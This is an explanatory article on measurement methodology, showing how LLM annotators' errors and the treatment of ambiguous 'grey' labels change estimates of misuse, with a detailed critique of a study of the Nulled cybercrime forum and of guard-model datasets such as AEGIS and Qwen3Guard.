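# Benign, grey and criminal labels: how LLM annotators' errors on ambiguous content distort estimates of misuse

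## What are benign, grey and criminal labels, and how do they become a rate?

Content labelling means sorting posts, messages or conversations into a fixed set of categories. Researchers who study crime forums and companies that run social networks and chatbots usually do it to estimate a proportion, such as the share of a forum that concerns crime or the share of chatbot users who ask for something harmful. People used to do the sorting, but large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, have taken over much of it, largely because they are fast and cheap. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLM labelling at the image-sharing site Pinterest takes about a fifteenth of the time of a human-only review and costs less than a tenth as much to run.

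The simplest schemes have two labels, harmful and harmless. Others add a third for whatever falls between, under names such as grey, borderline or dual-use. Three invented forum posts show what the third label is for:

- "Which Photoshop tool is best for fixing the colours in an old family photo?"
- "Selling 40 game accounts, all level 30 or higher. Message me for the list."
- "Bought a batch of stolen card numbers and half of them get declined. Can anyone help?"

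Hardly anyone would argue about the Photoshop question or the stolen cards, but the game accounts are harder to label. The seller may have built them up by hand or bought them from players who quit, which might break the game's terms of service but no law. Or the seller may have broken into them with leaked passwords. The advertisement would read the same in every case, so reading it more carefully doesn't help.

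Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum*, put such posts in a separate class when they had an LLM label about 121,000 opening posts from the forum Nulled. A post is crime-related if it directly promotes, sells, seeks or exchanges illegal goods, services or know-how, or clearly breaks the law. It is grey if it doesn't clearly break the law but may help someone who does, or if its legality and intent depend on context. Benign posts neither involve nor enable anything illegal or ethically questionable. Another label, "unclear", is for posts with too little information to judge, and is easy to confuse with grey. The account advertisement is grey because a reader knows what is for sale but not where it came from, while a post containing only a dead link and the word "thanks" is unclear.

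### Why a middle class exists

Much of the work behind cybercrime is ordinary computing. Whoever builds a fake shop's website and keeps its servers running asks the same technical questions as any other administrator. Hoheisel and colleagues call this the "neutrality of IT" and add that cybercrime has split into narrower, more repetitive jobs, which makes any one job harder to tell from legitimate work.

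Chatbot companies have run into the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". That request could come from a programmer who wants to patch the code or from an attacker who has obtained someone else's. Anthropic, describing the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Developing an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) falls under high-risk dual use, because professional testers do it every day with the owner's permission. Testers differ from criminals in who they are and what authorization they hold, and a request rarely proves either.

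With only two labels, an annotator has to guess whether an ambiguous item is benign or criminal, and the total doesn't show which labels were guesses. A grey label lets these items be counted separately, but it doesn't supply the facts needed to classify them as benign or criminal.

### From a text to a percentage

Every published rate describes a population, the full set of things it covers. At Pinterest, the population is all the content that received at least one view on a given day. Labelling all of it would cost too much, so Dobi and colleagues draw a sample. They give a higher chance of selection to items with many views and items that existing safety software scores as risky, because otherwise the sample might contain almost no violations. To correct for the uneven selection, they weight each sampled item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so an item that was ten times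 as likely to be selected as another gets a tenth of the weight.

The next component is the codebook, the written definitions and rules for each label. A human annotator reads it beforehand, while an LLM annotator receives it in the prompt along with the text to judge. The annotator assigns a label to each text, and someone counts the labels in a class and divides by a total. The result is the measured rate, the share of texts that the annotator put in that class. It changes slightly depending on whether the total includes "unclear" items. The reader wants to know the prevalence, the share that truly belongs in the class.

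A percentage also depends on the unit being counted. Imagine ten posts by five users, with 1,000 views in total. Two of the posts, by different users, are criminal, and together they received 610 views. Then 20% of posts are criminal, 40% of users posted criminal content, and 61% of views were of criminal posts. All three figures are correct. Similarly, a forty-message chatbot conversation with one harmful message can be counted as one harmful conversation or as one harmful message out of forty.

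Real figures diverge just as much. On Nulled, about 26% of opening posts were crime-related, but those threads drew 47% of all comments, and 37.5% of the users who started threads had started at least one such thread. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, seven times the share of messages (0.01%). Its suicide figures are 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but the ratio between them means little because the definitions also differ. The user figure includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

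Dobi and colleagues define prevalence as the number of views of violating content divided by all views, so a violating post that nobody saw adds nothing. This suits a company that wants to know what its users experienced, but a criminologist studying how many people on a forum deal in stolen goods needs a different denominator.

### Checking the labels against a reference

Suppose an LLM annotator labels 100 posts, and assume for now that each post has a known true class. The invented counts below compare the annotator's labels with the true classes.

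| True class | Labelled benign | Labelled grey | Labelled crime | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
| Grey | 4 | 28 | 8 | 40 |
| Crime | 1 | 4 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 37 | 35 | 28 | 100 |

Dividing each row by its total turns the table into a confusion matrix, which gives, for each true class, the proportion of items that received each label. Of the true crime posts, for instance, 80% received the crime label, 16% grey and 4% benign. If crime alone counts as harmful, four common measures follow:

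- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the proportion of truly harmful items that the annotator labelled harmful: 20 of 25, or 80%.
- Precision is the proportion of items with the harmful label that deserve it: 20 of 28, or 71%.
- The false positive rate is the proportion of items that are not truly harmful but got the harmful label anyway: 8 of 75, or 11%.
- Accuracy is the proportion of all items with the right label: 32 + 28 + 20 out of 100, or 80%.

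Precision and the false positive rate both depend on how many benign posts are wrongly flagged, but precision is calculated over all flagged posts and the false positive rate over all benign posts. Confusing the two leads to serious errors when harm is rare. Accuracy can also mislead. If 10 conversations in 1,000 are harmful, an annotator that labels everything benign is 99% accurate and has a recall of zero. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, note that researchers typically use accuracy only where the classes are of similar size, and suggest reporting precision and recall for each class.

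In practice, researchers don't have the true classes, so they use reference labels, usually from experts who apply the codebook to a small subset of the data. Experts also make mistakes, as Fang and colleagues warn, and when an LLM is right where the expert was wrong, its correct label counts as an error.

### Agreement, and agreement beyond chance

The usual way to test whether the reference labels are any good is to have several people label the same items independently and see how often they match. The share of matches is called percentage agreement, or raw agreement. Its weakness is that two people can match by chance, and if nearly everything belongs to one class, they will nearly always match by chance.

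Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It divides two annotators' agreement above the chance level by the maximum possible agreement above that level, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but is calculated from disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it also works with more than two annotators and with missing labels.

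*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each mark ten items 0 or 1. If 1 means "harmful", Meg marks two items harmful and Owen marks four, but they agree on only one of these. They also agree that five items are harmless, so their raw agreement is 60%, which seems passable.

For kappa, chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.4 (both say harmful) plus 0.8 × 0.6 (both say harmless), or 56%. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), about 0.09. Alpha uses the pool of all twenty labels, six harmful and fourteen harmless. Two labels drawn at random from the pool differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 44.2%. Meg and Owen differed on 40% of items, so alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.442, or 0.095. Both values mean that they agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

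The gap widens as one class gets rarer. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, describes a search for a type of phrase that makes up about 1% of a text. If two annotators each mark 1% of the text and never mark the same word, they still agree on 98% of it. Chance agreement at those proportions is 0.99² + 0.01², or 98.02%, so kappa is just below zero, which correctly reflects that the annotators found none of the same phrases.

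LLM annotators produce the same pattern. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge chatbot answers, most of them to requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people. They then translated the material into five other languages and checked whether each model gave the same verdict. Command-A's verdicts matched across languages 98.67% of the time on whether the answers were safe, with an alpha of 0.09, and 99.89% of the time on whether the chatbot had refused to answer, with an alpha of 0.00. GPT-4o-Mini never changed its verdict on either question, and its alpha is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero when only one label is used.

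Scholars have argued for decades about whether that is a flaw in the statistic. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) sets out both positions. Gwet objects that kappa's chance term wrongly treats every rating as if the annotator had assigned it at random. Kraemer and colleagues answer that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the items are nearly all alike. The second point matters more for estimating a rate. A low alpha beside 99% agreement means the sample gives little evidence that the annotators can spot the rare class, which is the class the rate measures, though it doesn't prove that they are bad at it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues sensibly report raw agreement alongside alpha.

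Raw agreement is hard to interpret on its own because the agreement expected by chance depends on how common each label is. OpenAI reports that clinicians who judged whether chatbot responses were desirable agreed 71–77% of the time. At 74% agreement, if half the responses were desirable, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa about 0.48. If four in five were desirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa about 0.19.

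A fairly high alpha can also be misleading. In a hypothetical example from Artstein, two annotators sort 100 questions and 100 statements into information requests, offers and assertions. "Offer" is the ambiguous middle label, since "Would you like some tea?" can be a question or an offer. Alpha is very poor on the questions (0.058) and on the statements (0.187), but it is 0.698 on all the items together because questions are easy to tell from statements. Annotators who never confuse Photoshop with stolen cards could get a similar score while labelling the game accounts almost at random. A benign–grey–crime scheme therefore needs separate agreement figures for the borderline items.

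The labels also have an order, and alpha can reflect it by treating a benign–crime mismatch as worse than a benign–grey one. On one of Krippendorff's worked data sets, changing the distance rule, which sets how much each kind of mismatch counts, moves alpha from 0.743 to 0.815 with the same labels, so a reported alpha is incomplete without its distance rule.

### Sampling error, labelling error and ambiguity

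Agreement is necessary for correct labels but doesn't guarantee them, since annotators can share a mistake and an LLM can repeat its own. Fang and colleagues had an LLM score how specific students' study goals were, from 0 to 2, and compared ten of its scores with an expert's. The model scored higher than the expert seven times and never lower. It was giving credit for measurable and actionable goals, but neither quality was part of the expert's rubric for specificity. Revising the prompt eventually raised alpha from 0.222 to 0.894. Scoring more goals with the old prompt would only have produced more inflated scores.

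This was labelling error, because the annotator assigned a label that the codebook rules out. Sampling error comes from which items happen to enter the sample and, unlike labelling error, shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose a whole forum has the same proportions as the table of 100 posts, so that true prevalence is 25% and the annotator labels 28% of posts as crime. A simple random sample of 100 posts gives a 95% margin of about 9 percentage points either way. With 10,000 posts the margin is about 0.9 points, which puts the estimated rate between roughly 27% and 29% and excludes the true rate of 25%. The margin doesn't account for the annotator's mistakes because the usual formula covers sampling error only. Hoheisel and colleagues labelled every opening post on Nulled that was left after cleaning the data, so the forum's own rate has no sampling error, and any error in it comes from the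 labels.

Ambiguity differs from both of these because an ambiguous item, like the game accounts, has more than one defensible label. A sample a hundred times larger contains about a hundred times as many such items. A codebook can settle some cases with a rule. The Nulled instructions put offers of accounts in the grey class even where the service itself is legal. Under that rule, labelling the second invented post "benign" is an error, though without the rule a reasonable person could defend that label. When Pinterest's experts re-examine the LLM's false positives, they typically find material close to the policy line and seldom anything innocent. Dobi and colleagues still count these items as errors because their metric follows the written policy.

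Two experts can apply the same codebook faithfully and still disagree about a post if the rules don't settle how to label it. Such a post can't be entered in a confusion matrix, because each item goes in the row of its true class and this post has no single true class.

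## How was the three-level scheme used to measure crime on the Nulled forum?

On 6 May 2016, hackers published the user database of Nulled, a forum where members discussed leaks, coding, ways to make money and cracked software (paid programs altered to run without a licence). SecurityWeek reported that the file covered more than 536,000 accounts and over 800,000 private messages, and that members also traded compromised credentials. The public breach register Have I Been Pwned lists 599,000 accounts in its entry *Nulled.cr Data Breach* and describes Nulled as a "cracking community forum". The forum had grown to over five million users by the time investigators from several countries seized it in January 2025, according to the US Justice Department's *Cracked and Nulled Marketplaces Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

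Hoheisel and colleagues used the leaked database in a study published in March 2026. The data run from January 2015 to May 2016 and contain about 3.5 million posts by nearly 300,000 users. The forum was much smaller then than when police closed it. None of the users agreed to take part, but the researchers removed as much identifying information as they could and had approval from ethics committees at the universities of Twente and Montréal.

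The study labelled only the posts that open a thread, 121,031 of them, or about 3.5% of all posts. This made the labelling manageable, but only 11% of users, roughly 33,000, ever opened a thread (the paper gives both 32,127 and 33,127). The other 89% only commented or sent private messages, so the study has no labels for what they wrote themselves.

### The theory of drift

The three levels come from the sociologist David Matza's theory, developed in the 1960s, that most young delinquents have no lasting commitment to crime and drift between lawful and criminal behaviour. Goldsmith and Brewer applied the idea to the internet in 2015 as "digital drift", and in 2023 Hughes and Hutchings, in *Digital Drift and the Evolution of a Large Cybercrime Forum*, used it to study how a forum changed over time.

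Paquet-Clouston and Vincendon (2025), in *Extending drift theory to cybercrime forum participation*, applied the scheme to individual members. Paquet-Clouston also worked on the Nulled study. They studied 105 "digital workers" on cybercrime forums and found that most took part only occasionally, many posted benign or ambiguous content, and a small fraction showed consistent criminal involvement. They describe such people as neither fully law-abiding nor openly criminal, and argue that an observer can confirm involvement in crime only when someone discloses it.

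Hoheisel and colleagues write about "crime disclosure" rather than crime because their labels grade what a post reveals. A post is benign if it reveals nothing illegal, grey if the legality of what it reveals depends on context, and crime-related if it reveals something openly illegal.

Drift, however, is a state of a person, while the labels apply to posts. A career thief and a student selling an old account might post the same grey advertisement for game accounts. Neither is drifting, since the thief is committed to crime and the student isn't involved in it.

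### The instructions for GPT-4.1

The annotator was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. For each thread it received the name of the sub-forum, the title, the text of the opening post and a summary of the comments. The prompt has four steps: summarize the core purpose of the post; determine whether it promotes, facilitates or discusses criminal behaviour; evaluate whether that behaviour is clearly illegal, context-dependent or benign; and conclude with one label. The model was instructed to reply with the label alone, so there are no written reasons to check.

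Some rules apply to every post. The model should ignore third-party material such as reposted news about other people's crimes, and it should not speculate beyond what a post states or clearly implies. When in doubt it should choose the less severe category, unless there is a direct indication of criminal intent or context. The prompt then lists what belongs under each label:

| Label | What the prompt assigns to it |
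|---|---|
| Crime-related | Cracked or pirated software, including requests for it; hacking tools, malware and phishing; suspicious get-rich-quick schemes, referral scams, and giveaways that require registration for an unknown reward |
| Grey | Accounts or credentials that someone shares, buys, sells or requests; game cheats, scripts and bots; discount services and gift card shops that seem suspicious but show no clear sign of fraud; giveaways that aren't obvious scams |
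| Benign | Legitimate guides and modding tutorials; questions about games, technology or the forum itself; official software and promotions; ordinary sales of one's own services |
| Unclear | Posts with too little context for any other label |

These assignments partly determine the result before the model reads any posts. The most important one is the grey label for offers of accounts or credentials. The Justice Department lists stolen login credentials first among the goods sold on Nulled. An explicit advertisement for them is grey according to the list in the prompt, but crime-related under the study's general definition, because it sells something illegal. The rule about doubt doesn't specify which label applies.

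Meanwhile, a request for a free copy of Photoshop is classed as crime, because requests for cracked software count. Another team could reasonably have done the opposite, treating small-scale piracy as grey and the trade in logins as crime. That would change the split between grey and crime on the same forum, but we can't tell by how much, since the study doesn't break the crime class down by type of offence.

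The same rule affects how to interpret the grey class, the largest of the three. It places an advertisement for accounts in that class however openly the post is worded, and does the same with a discussion of game cheats, which is rarely evidence of any crime. A large grey class may therefore show only that Nulled's members were very interested in accounts and cheats. Hoheisel and colleagues suggest that many users keep their posts ambiguous on purpose, to attract customers while preserving deniability, and some surely do. Researchers would have to sort the grey posts by topic to distinguish between these explanations, and Hoheisel and colleagues recommend categorizing the posts in future work.

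The rule about doubt should move labels from crime to grey and from grey to benign, which makes the crime figure more conservative. The exception for criminal context weakens that effect, because on a forum like Nulled the name of a sub-forum may already suggest such a context. The rule also overlaps with the "unclear" label. A model that can't tell what a post is about could answer "unclear" or pick the milder of two classes, and both answers follow the instructions.

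Because the model sees a summary of the comments, its label for a post can also reflect what other people wrote in reply. Suppose a newcomer asks why a game won't accept a password, and the replies turn into offers of other people's accounts. The summary mentions accounts, so the model may label the question grey. That label is defensible as a description of the thread, but the study also counts it as something the newcomer disclosed.

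### What the labels added up to

| Label | Opening posts | Share of opening posts | Comments in those threads | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 49,278 | 40.71% | 1,394,872 | 41.37% |
| Benign | 36,328 | 30.01% | 342,047 | 10.14% |
| Crime-related | 30,944 | 25.57% | 1,581,104 | 46.90% |
| Unclear | 4,481 | 3.70% | 53,405 | 1.58% |

Leaving out the unclear posts would raise the crime share to 26.6%. With or without them, the main result is that the model labelled the opening post as crime-related in about a quarter of threads.

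Among users who started threads, 37.5% wrote at least one crime-related opening post, and about 14% wrote only crime-related ones. 22.8% started only grey threads, and 30.9% only benign ones. The researchers also used the labels to trace how users moved between levels and to predict who sent private messages.

Hoheisel and colleagues write in the abstract and discussion that over two-thirds of users posted only benign or grey content, but their results section gives 62.6%, about 1,300 people short of two-thirds. They also write that more than a third of users disclosed criminal activity. This applies to users who started threads. The 37.5% of them who disclosed criminal activity are about 12,400 people, or 4% of the nearly 300,000 users in the data. The true figure for the whole forum could be much higher than 4%, because most users never had a post labelled, but the study doesn't support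 applying "a third" to all of them.

### How comments inherit a label

Each comment takes the label of the post that opened its thread instead of being labelled separately. A comment that reads "thanks, works great" under a cracked program therefore counts towards the 46.90%, as does a warning that the program contains a virus. The figure measures how much of the forum's conversation took place in threads that the model labelled crime-related, not the share of comments that are criminal.

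Inheritance also makes some labels far more important than others. Dividing the totals gives about 51 comments per crime-related thread and 9 per benign one. The paper reports 58 and 12, probably because it leaves out threads with no comments. The standard deviation around the mean of 58 is 455, so a few threads are very large. The average of the squared counts can't exceed the largest count multiplied by the mean, so the largest crime-related thread must have at least (455² + 58²) / 58 comments, or about 3,600.

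If that one thread belonged in the grey class, the crime share of comments would fall by about 0.1 percentage points, more than a hundred times the drop in the crime share of opening posts, which would be less than 0.001 points. A few dozen mistakes among the largest threads could therefore noticeably change the 46.90% figure for comments while leaving the 25.57% figure for opening posts almost unchanged.

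An accuracy test on ordinary opening posts helps little here, because it gives a thread with 3,600 comments the same weight as a thread with none. A better test for the comment figure would sample threads in proportion to their number of comments, much as Pinterest is more likely to sample heavily viewed items.

### Accuracy on 100 posts

Four researchers labelled 100 posts as a reference, and GPT-4.1 gave the same label on 83 of them. If the reference labels fell in roughly the same proportions as the forum's, an annotator that always answered "grey" would score about 41%. Chance agreement would then be 32%, and Cohen's kappa for GPT-4.1 would be about 0.75.

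But the test covered only 100 posts. If they were drawn at random, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 74% to 89%, using Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual one for small samples. Across all 121,031 posts, that means roughly 13,000 to 31,000 wrong labels, with a central estimate of 20,600. The upper figure is about the size of the whole crime class, which has 30,944 posts.

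Each class has even fewer test posts. With the forum's proportions, only about 26 of the 100 posts would be crime-related. If GPT-4.1 caught 21 of those, its recall would be 81%, with an interval from 62% to 91%. That result would be compatible with GPT-4.1 finding nine in ten crime posts or missing more than a third of them.

To develop their prompt, Hoheisel and colleagues tried minimal and detailed guidelines, step-by-step reasoning, and different ways of dividing the instructions. They wanted high accuracy against human labels without making the prompt too specific. This is sensible, but accuracy on the posts used to choose a prompt tends to overstate how well it works, so the final score should come from other posts.

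*When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to check product data from online shops. A change to the prompt seemed to fix errors on a small validation sample but failed on the full dataset.

### Why ten matching answers can all be wrong

Hoheisel and colleagues also ran the model ten times on 100 threads. On average, two runs agreed on 95% of the labels. Unlike the 83%, this figure measures only whether the model repeats its labels, not whether they are right, because the runs were compared with each other and not with reference labels. The researchers nevertheless cite both figures as evidence that the labelling works well.

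Ten runs make 45 pairs for each thread, so 5% disagreement over 100 threads comes to 225 mismatched pairs. The same 5% average could come from 25 threads on which one run differed from the other nine (nine mismatches each), or from nine threads on which the runs split five against five (25 mismatches each). The evenly split threads would be good candidates for truly ambiguous posts and worth reading closely, while threads with a single differing answer would matter much less.

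Disagreement between runs sets a minimum for the error rate, but not a maximum. If each thread has one correct label, at least one of two runs is wrong whenever they differ, so 5% disagreement implies an average error rate of at least 2.5%. The actual rate could be higher, because a model that always mistakes discussions of game cheats for discussions of cracked software will make the same error in every run, and this produces no disagreement.

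Unless their test sets differ greatly, the two tests together show that GPT-4.1 repeats most of its errors. If the 17% of errors were random slips, equally likely on every post in every run, two runs would both be right on 0.83 × 0.83, or 69%, of posts. Even if they always made the same mistake when both were wrong, they would agree on only 72% of posts. The actual figure is 95%. Running the model again and taking the most common answer would therefore leave most of its errors in place.

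Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, found the same gap in a much larger experiment. They had seven LLMs label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, three times under each of 12 task designs. The designs all used the same definitions but differed in ways most researchers would consider harmless: whether the model answered both questions together or separately, whether it saw tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and whether it also had to state its confidence.

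The median kappa was 0.91 between runs with the same model and design, 0.76 between designs with the same model and tweets, and 0.54 against the majority label from human annotators. All seven models showed the same order. Reiter and colleagues note that the human majority isn't the truth about what is offensive, but anyone who had looked only at the repeated runs would have thought the labels much more trustworthy than they were.

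The measured rate of hate speech in the same tweets also varied, from 14.5% to 53.0% across all combinations of model and design. For offensive language, the margin of error from sampling alone was 1.5 percentage points either way. Adding the variation between designs and models raised it to 12.8 points. Presenting tweets in batches lowered the measured rate of offensive language by 5.9 points on average, and asking for a confidence score raised it by 2.3 points.

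Those margins shouldn't be applied to the Nulled figures, because they were measured on hate speech rather than account trading, and GPT-4.1 wasn't among the seven models tested, some of which were small and erratic. But the 25.57% comes from one model with one prompt, and ten runs of that combination don't show what another sensible prompt would have produced.

Prompt wording is another source of variation, which Reiter and colleagues held constant. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) compared prompts with the same meaning and found that small changes in phrasing could shift the labels considerably, especially in tasks that require interpretation. Deciding whether a gift card shop "feels suspicious" is a task of this kind.

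### The direction of the errors

Hoheisel and colleagues report that GPT-4.1's mistakes typically differed from the reference by only one category, which means it seldom confused criminal posts with benign ones. But grey is one category away from criminal, so a one-category error can still distort the crime share by moving a post into or out of the criminal class.

An accuracy of 83% with one-step errors could mean that seventeen grey posts were labelled as crime, which would make the reported crime share too high, or that seventeen crime posts were labelled as grey, which would make it too low. The true share could fall anywhere in a wide range between these two cases. The paper doesn't include a confusion matrix, which would show the direction of the errors, and it reports the model's rates without adjusting for error.

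The overall accuracy can't replace that table. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can bias later estimates if its errors are related to what the researcher is studying. This could happen on Nulled. If the model confused account sales with crime more often than it mislabelled game tips, its errors would be concentrated among traders, who may well differ from other members in how much they post and whom they message.

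The researchers also acknowledge that the four labels were hard to tell apart in practice and that their definitions are imperfect. They studied one forum over about a year and a half, and the data may overrepresent persistent users because some posts disappeared before the leak. They had no records of offences or convictions to compare with the posts, so "crime-related" isn't a legal finding. Some of what they counted may be minor, since an earlier study by Pastrana and colleagues found that most forum users engaged in minor deviance or no crime at all. On the other hand, Hoheisel and colleagues expect that more users are involved in crime than the posts reveal, because some keep quiet about it. Such an undercount would remain even if every label were correct.

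The researchers argue that human annotators are also inconsistent, even after training. This is fair, since one person would need about 2,000 hours to label the forum at one minute per post, and would probably label the last thousand posts less carefully than the first. But inconsistency distorts a percentage less than a shared bias does, because when several coders make different mistakes, some of them cancel out in the total. GPT-4.1 applied one reading of the prompt to all 121,031 posts, and the repeated runs suggest that it made the same mistakes each time.

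Running the same model again will soon be difficult. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 for developers on 14 January 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Luna instead, though it may offer some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown. A new model would make its own errors. When Reiter and colleagues had two OpenAI models label the same tweets, the estimated share of hate speech was 39.8% with GPT-4o-mini and 18.6% with GPT-5.4. However, someone with the existing human and GPT-4.1 labels for the 100 test posts could fill in the missing confusion matrix in an afternoon, without running any model.

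## What does a middle label mean, and how far does its treatment move the count?

Even if GPT-4.1 had labelled every opening post on Nulled correctly, the harmful share would still depend on how the grey posts are counted. It is 66.3% under the strict count, which adds the grey posts (40.71%) to the crime-related ones (25.57%), and 25.6% under the loose count, which treats grey posts as harmless.

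Both figures are correct sums of the same labels. The loose count is the share of opening posts that openly disclose a crime. The strict count also includes posts that might help someone commit a crime and posts whose legality depends on context. Errors come from describing these figures wrongly. Under the study's codebook, it is false to say that two-thirds of the posts are criminal. It is also false to say that three-quarters have nothing to do with crime, because that group would include every grey post.

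Hoheisel and colleagues group the grey posts both ways. When they write that most users show restraint, they put grey together with benign. Later they suggest that grey posts may be a proxy for implicit crime disclosure, which would put grey together with crime. The choice matters for every figure that one can calculate from their labels:

| What is counted | Loose count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
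| Opening posts | 25.6% | 66.3% |
| Comments, using the label of the thread | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Users who started threads, with at least one such post | 37.5% | 69.1% |
| Opening posts from 2015 | 24.8% | 63.0% |
| Opening posts from January to May 2016 | 28.1% | 77.2% |

The last two rows show that the choice also affects trends. Between 2015 and early 2016, the loose count rose by 3.3 percentage points and the strict count by 14.2. The difference arose because grey posts grew from 38% to 49% of the total. Someone who saw only the loose count would conclude that the forum had barely changed. We can't tell from the labels whether it got worse, because that depends on what the additional grey posts were.

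Both counts treat unclear posts as harmless. Adding those to the strict count as well would bring it to 70.0% of all opening posts.

### Five reasons to put an item in the middle

Which count makes more sense depends on why the items were given the middle label. There are at least five possible reasons, and a single label can cover all of them.

| Reason | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
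| Legality depends on context | An advertisement for 40 game accounts | Facts about where the accounts came from |
| Policies differ | A very dark joke in a chatbot conversation | A decision about whose policy applies |
| The annotator is unsure | A question about a "rat", read by someone who doesn't know that this means a remote access trojan, a tool for secretly controlling another computer | Training, a dictionary or a better-informed annotator |
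| The harm is milder | An insult, in a scheme designed mainly to catch threats | A rule about how severe the harm must be |
| Information is missing | A dead link and the word "thanks" | The missing page |

More context helps with the game accounts and the dead link, if someone can get it. It doesn't help with the insult, which everyone already understands, so the codebook has to set a threshold there. The joke also needs a codebook, but someone first has to choose between policies, and knowing which product the chatbot belongs to may help with that choice. Doubt about the word "rat" comes from the annotator rather than the post.

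A rule like the Nulled one for account offers makes the labels more consistent, but nobody learns from it whether the accounts were stolen.

Sometimes information is missing because researchers removed it. Hoheisel and colleagues removed web addresses and quoted text from posts before labelling them. One of their published examples of a grey post begins with a removed link, followed by a remark that it is useful mainly for accounts on Origin, a games platform. The post is grey at least partly because the link, its most informative part, is gone and could have led to a list of stolen logins or to something harmless.

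How to count a grey post also depends on which of the five reasons applies. The seller of the game accounts either stole them or didn't. If every grey post were like that one, and the benign and crime labels were correct, enough investigation would show whether each grey post was benign or criminal, and the true share would lie between the loose and strict counts. In a policy dispute there is no hidden fact to find, so the loose count is right under a lenient policy and the strict count under a severe one. Where the middle class means milder harm, both counts lose the annotator's distinction between milder and more serious harm, so it's better to report the middle class separately.

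### One label for grey areas and for doubt

NVIDIA has published two datasets whose middle label mixes several of these reasons. Both contain conversations between people and LLMs and are used mainly to train guard models, which screen users' messages to a chatbot and its replies. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) introduced the label "Needs Caution" so that annotators wouldn't have to call an ambiguous text unsafe. Developers who train a guard model on the data can then decide whether to block or allow such texts.

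Annotators of the successor dataset, *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), were instructed to choose "Needs Caution" if they weren't sure whether a text was toxic or if the context was insufficient. The researchers also describe the label as a way to handle grey areas such as dark humour, which users of a gaming assistant might tolerate better than business users. So the label covers an annotator's doubt, missing information and differences in policy, and the finished dataset doesn't record which one applied. A second reading might remove the doubt, but it wouldn't resolve differences in policy.

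Projects then treat the label differently. In the 2024 work, the researchers trained two versions of the same guard model, a "Defensive" one with "Needs Caution" mapped to unsafe and a "Permissive" one with it mapped to safe. In the 2025 work, they mapped it to safe in every experiment and left the defensive variant for later. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings*, Zheng, Rana and Stolcke (2024) deleted all such items from both the training and test data. Citing one of the NVIDIA researchers, they add that evaluations on Aegis always count the ambiguous items as unsafe.

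In the test set of the first Aegis dataset, the treatment of ambiguous items changes the unsafe share by up to 12 percentage points. Human annotators labelled 639 of the 1,199 items unsafe, 412 safe and 148 ambiguous. With the same labels, the unsafe share is 53.3% if the ambiguous items count as safe, 60.8% if they are excluded, and 65.6% if they count as unsafe.

After the ambiguous items are deleted, the 60.8% matches the unsafe share in the full set only if those items are unsafe about as often as the others, and there is little reason to expect that. Deletion also makes the test easier. Zheng and colleagues compare their small model's score of 0.89 with the 0.85 that NVIDIA reported for its Defensive model, but NVIDIA's test contained 148 ambiguous items and theirs contained none, so the comparison probably favors the small model.

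### A label built from two models' conflicts

The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba took a different approach with its guard model, which labels content as safe, controversial or unsafe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). The team defines content as controversial if its harmfulness may depend on context or be judged differently in different applications. It had few such examples in its human-labelled or synthetic data, so it constructed the controversial label from data that was mostly labelled only safe or unsafe.

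The method relies on something the team noticed in early experiments. Changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples in the training data changes how tolerant the resulting model is, and borderline texts then switch from one label to the other. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the training data, more than 1.19 million prompts and responses, into two halves, A and B.
2. Train two models on half A with different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that one tends to answer "unsafe" (the strict model) and the other "safe" (the loose model).
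3. Let both models label half B. If they agree on an item, it gets the label they agree on. If they conflict, it becomes controversial.
4. Swap the halves and repeat, so that every item gets its label from models that didn't train on it.

The team then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to clean up remaining mistakes in the labels, and trained the guard models on the result.

This is a clever way to get many middle labels cheaply, but the procedure doesn't quite match the definition. It finds items near the line that models trained on this data draw between safe and unsafe. A harmless question with odd wording could get a middle label even though no two companies would disagree about it. A topic on which countries have opposite laws could get the same label from both models, because both learned from the same collection of examples.

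The size of the controversial class also depends partly on the two mixes, which the team chose by checking how the models performed on a validation set. If the mixes had been nearly identical, the models would seldom have disagreed and hardly any items would have been controversial. More extreme mixes would have produced more controversial items. If Qwen3Guard labels 8% of a month's chatbot prompts controversial, that figure therefore reflects the choice of mixes as well as the users' behaviour.

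### The same labels, opposite scores
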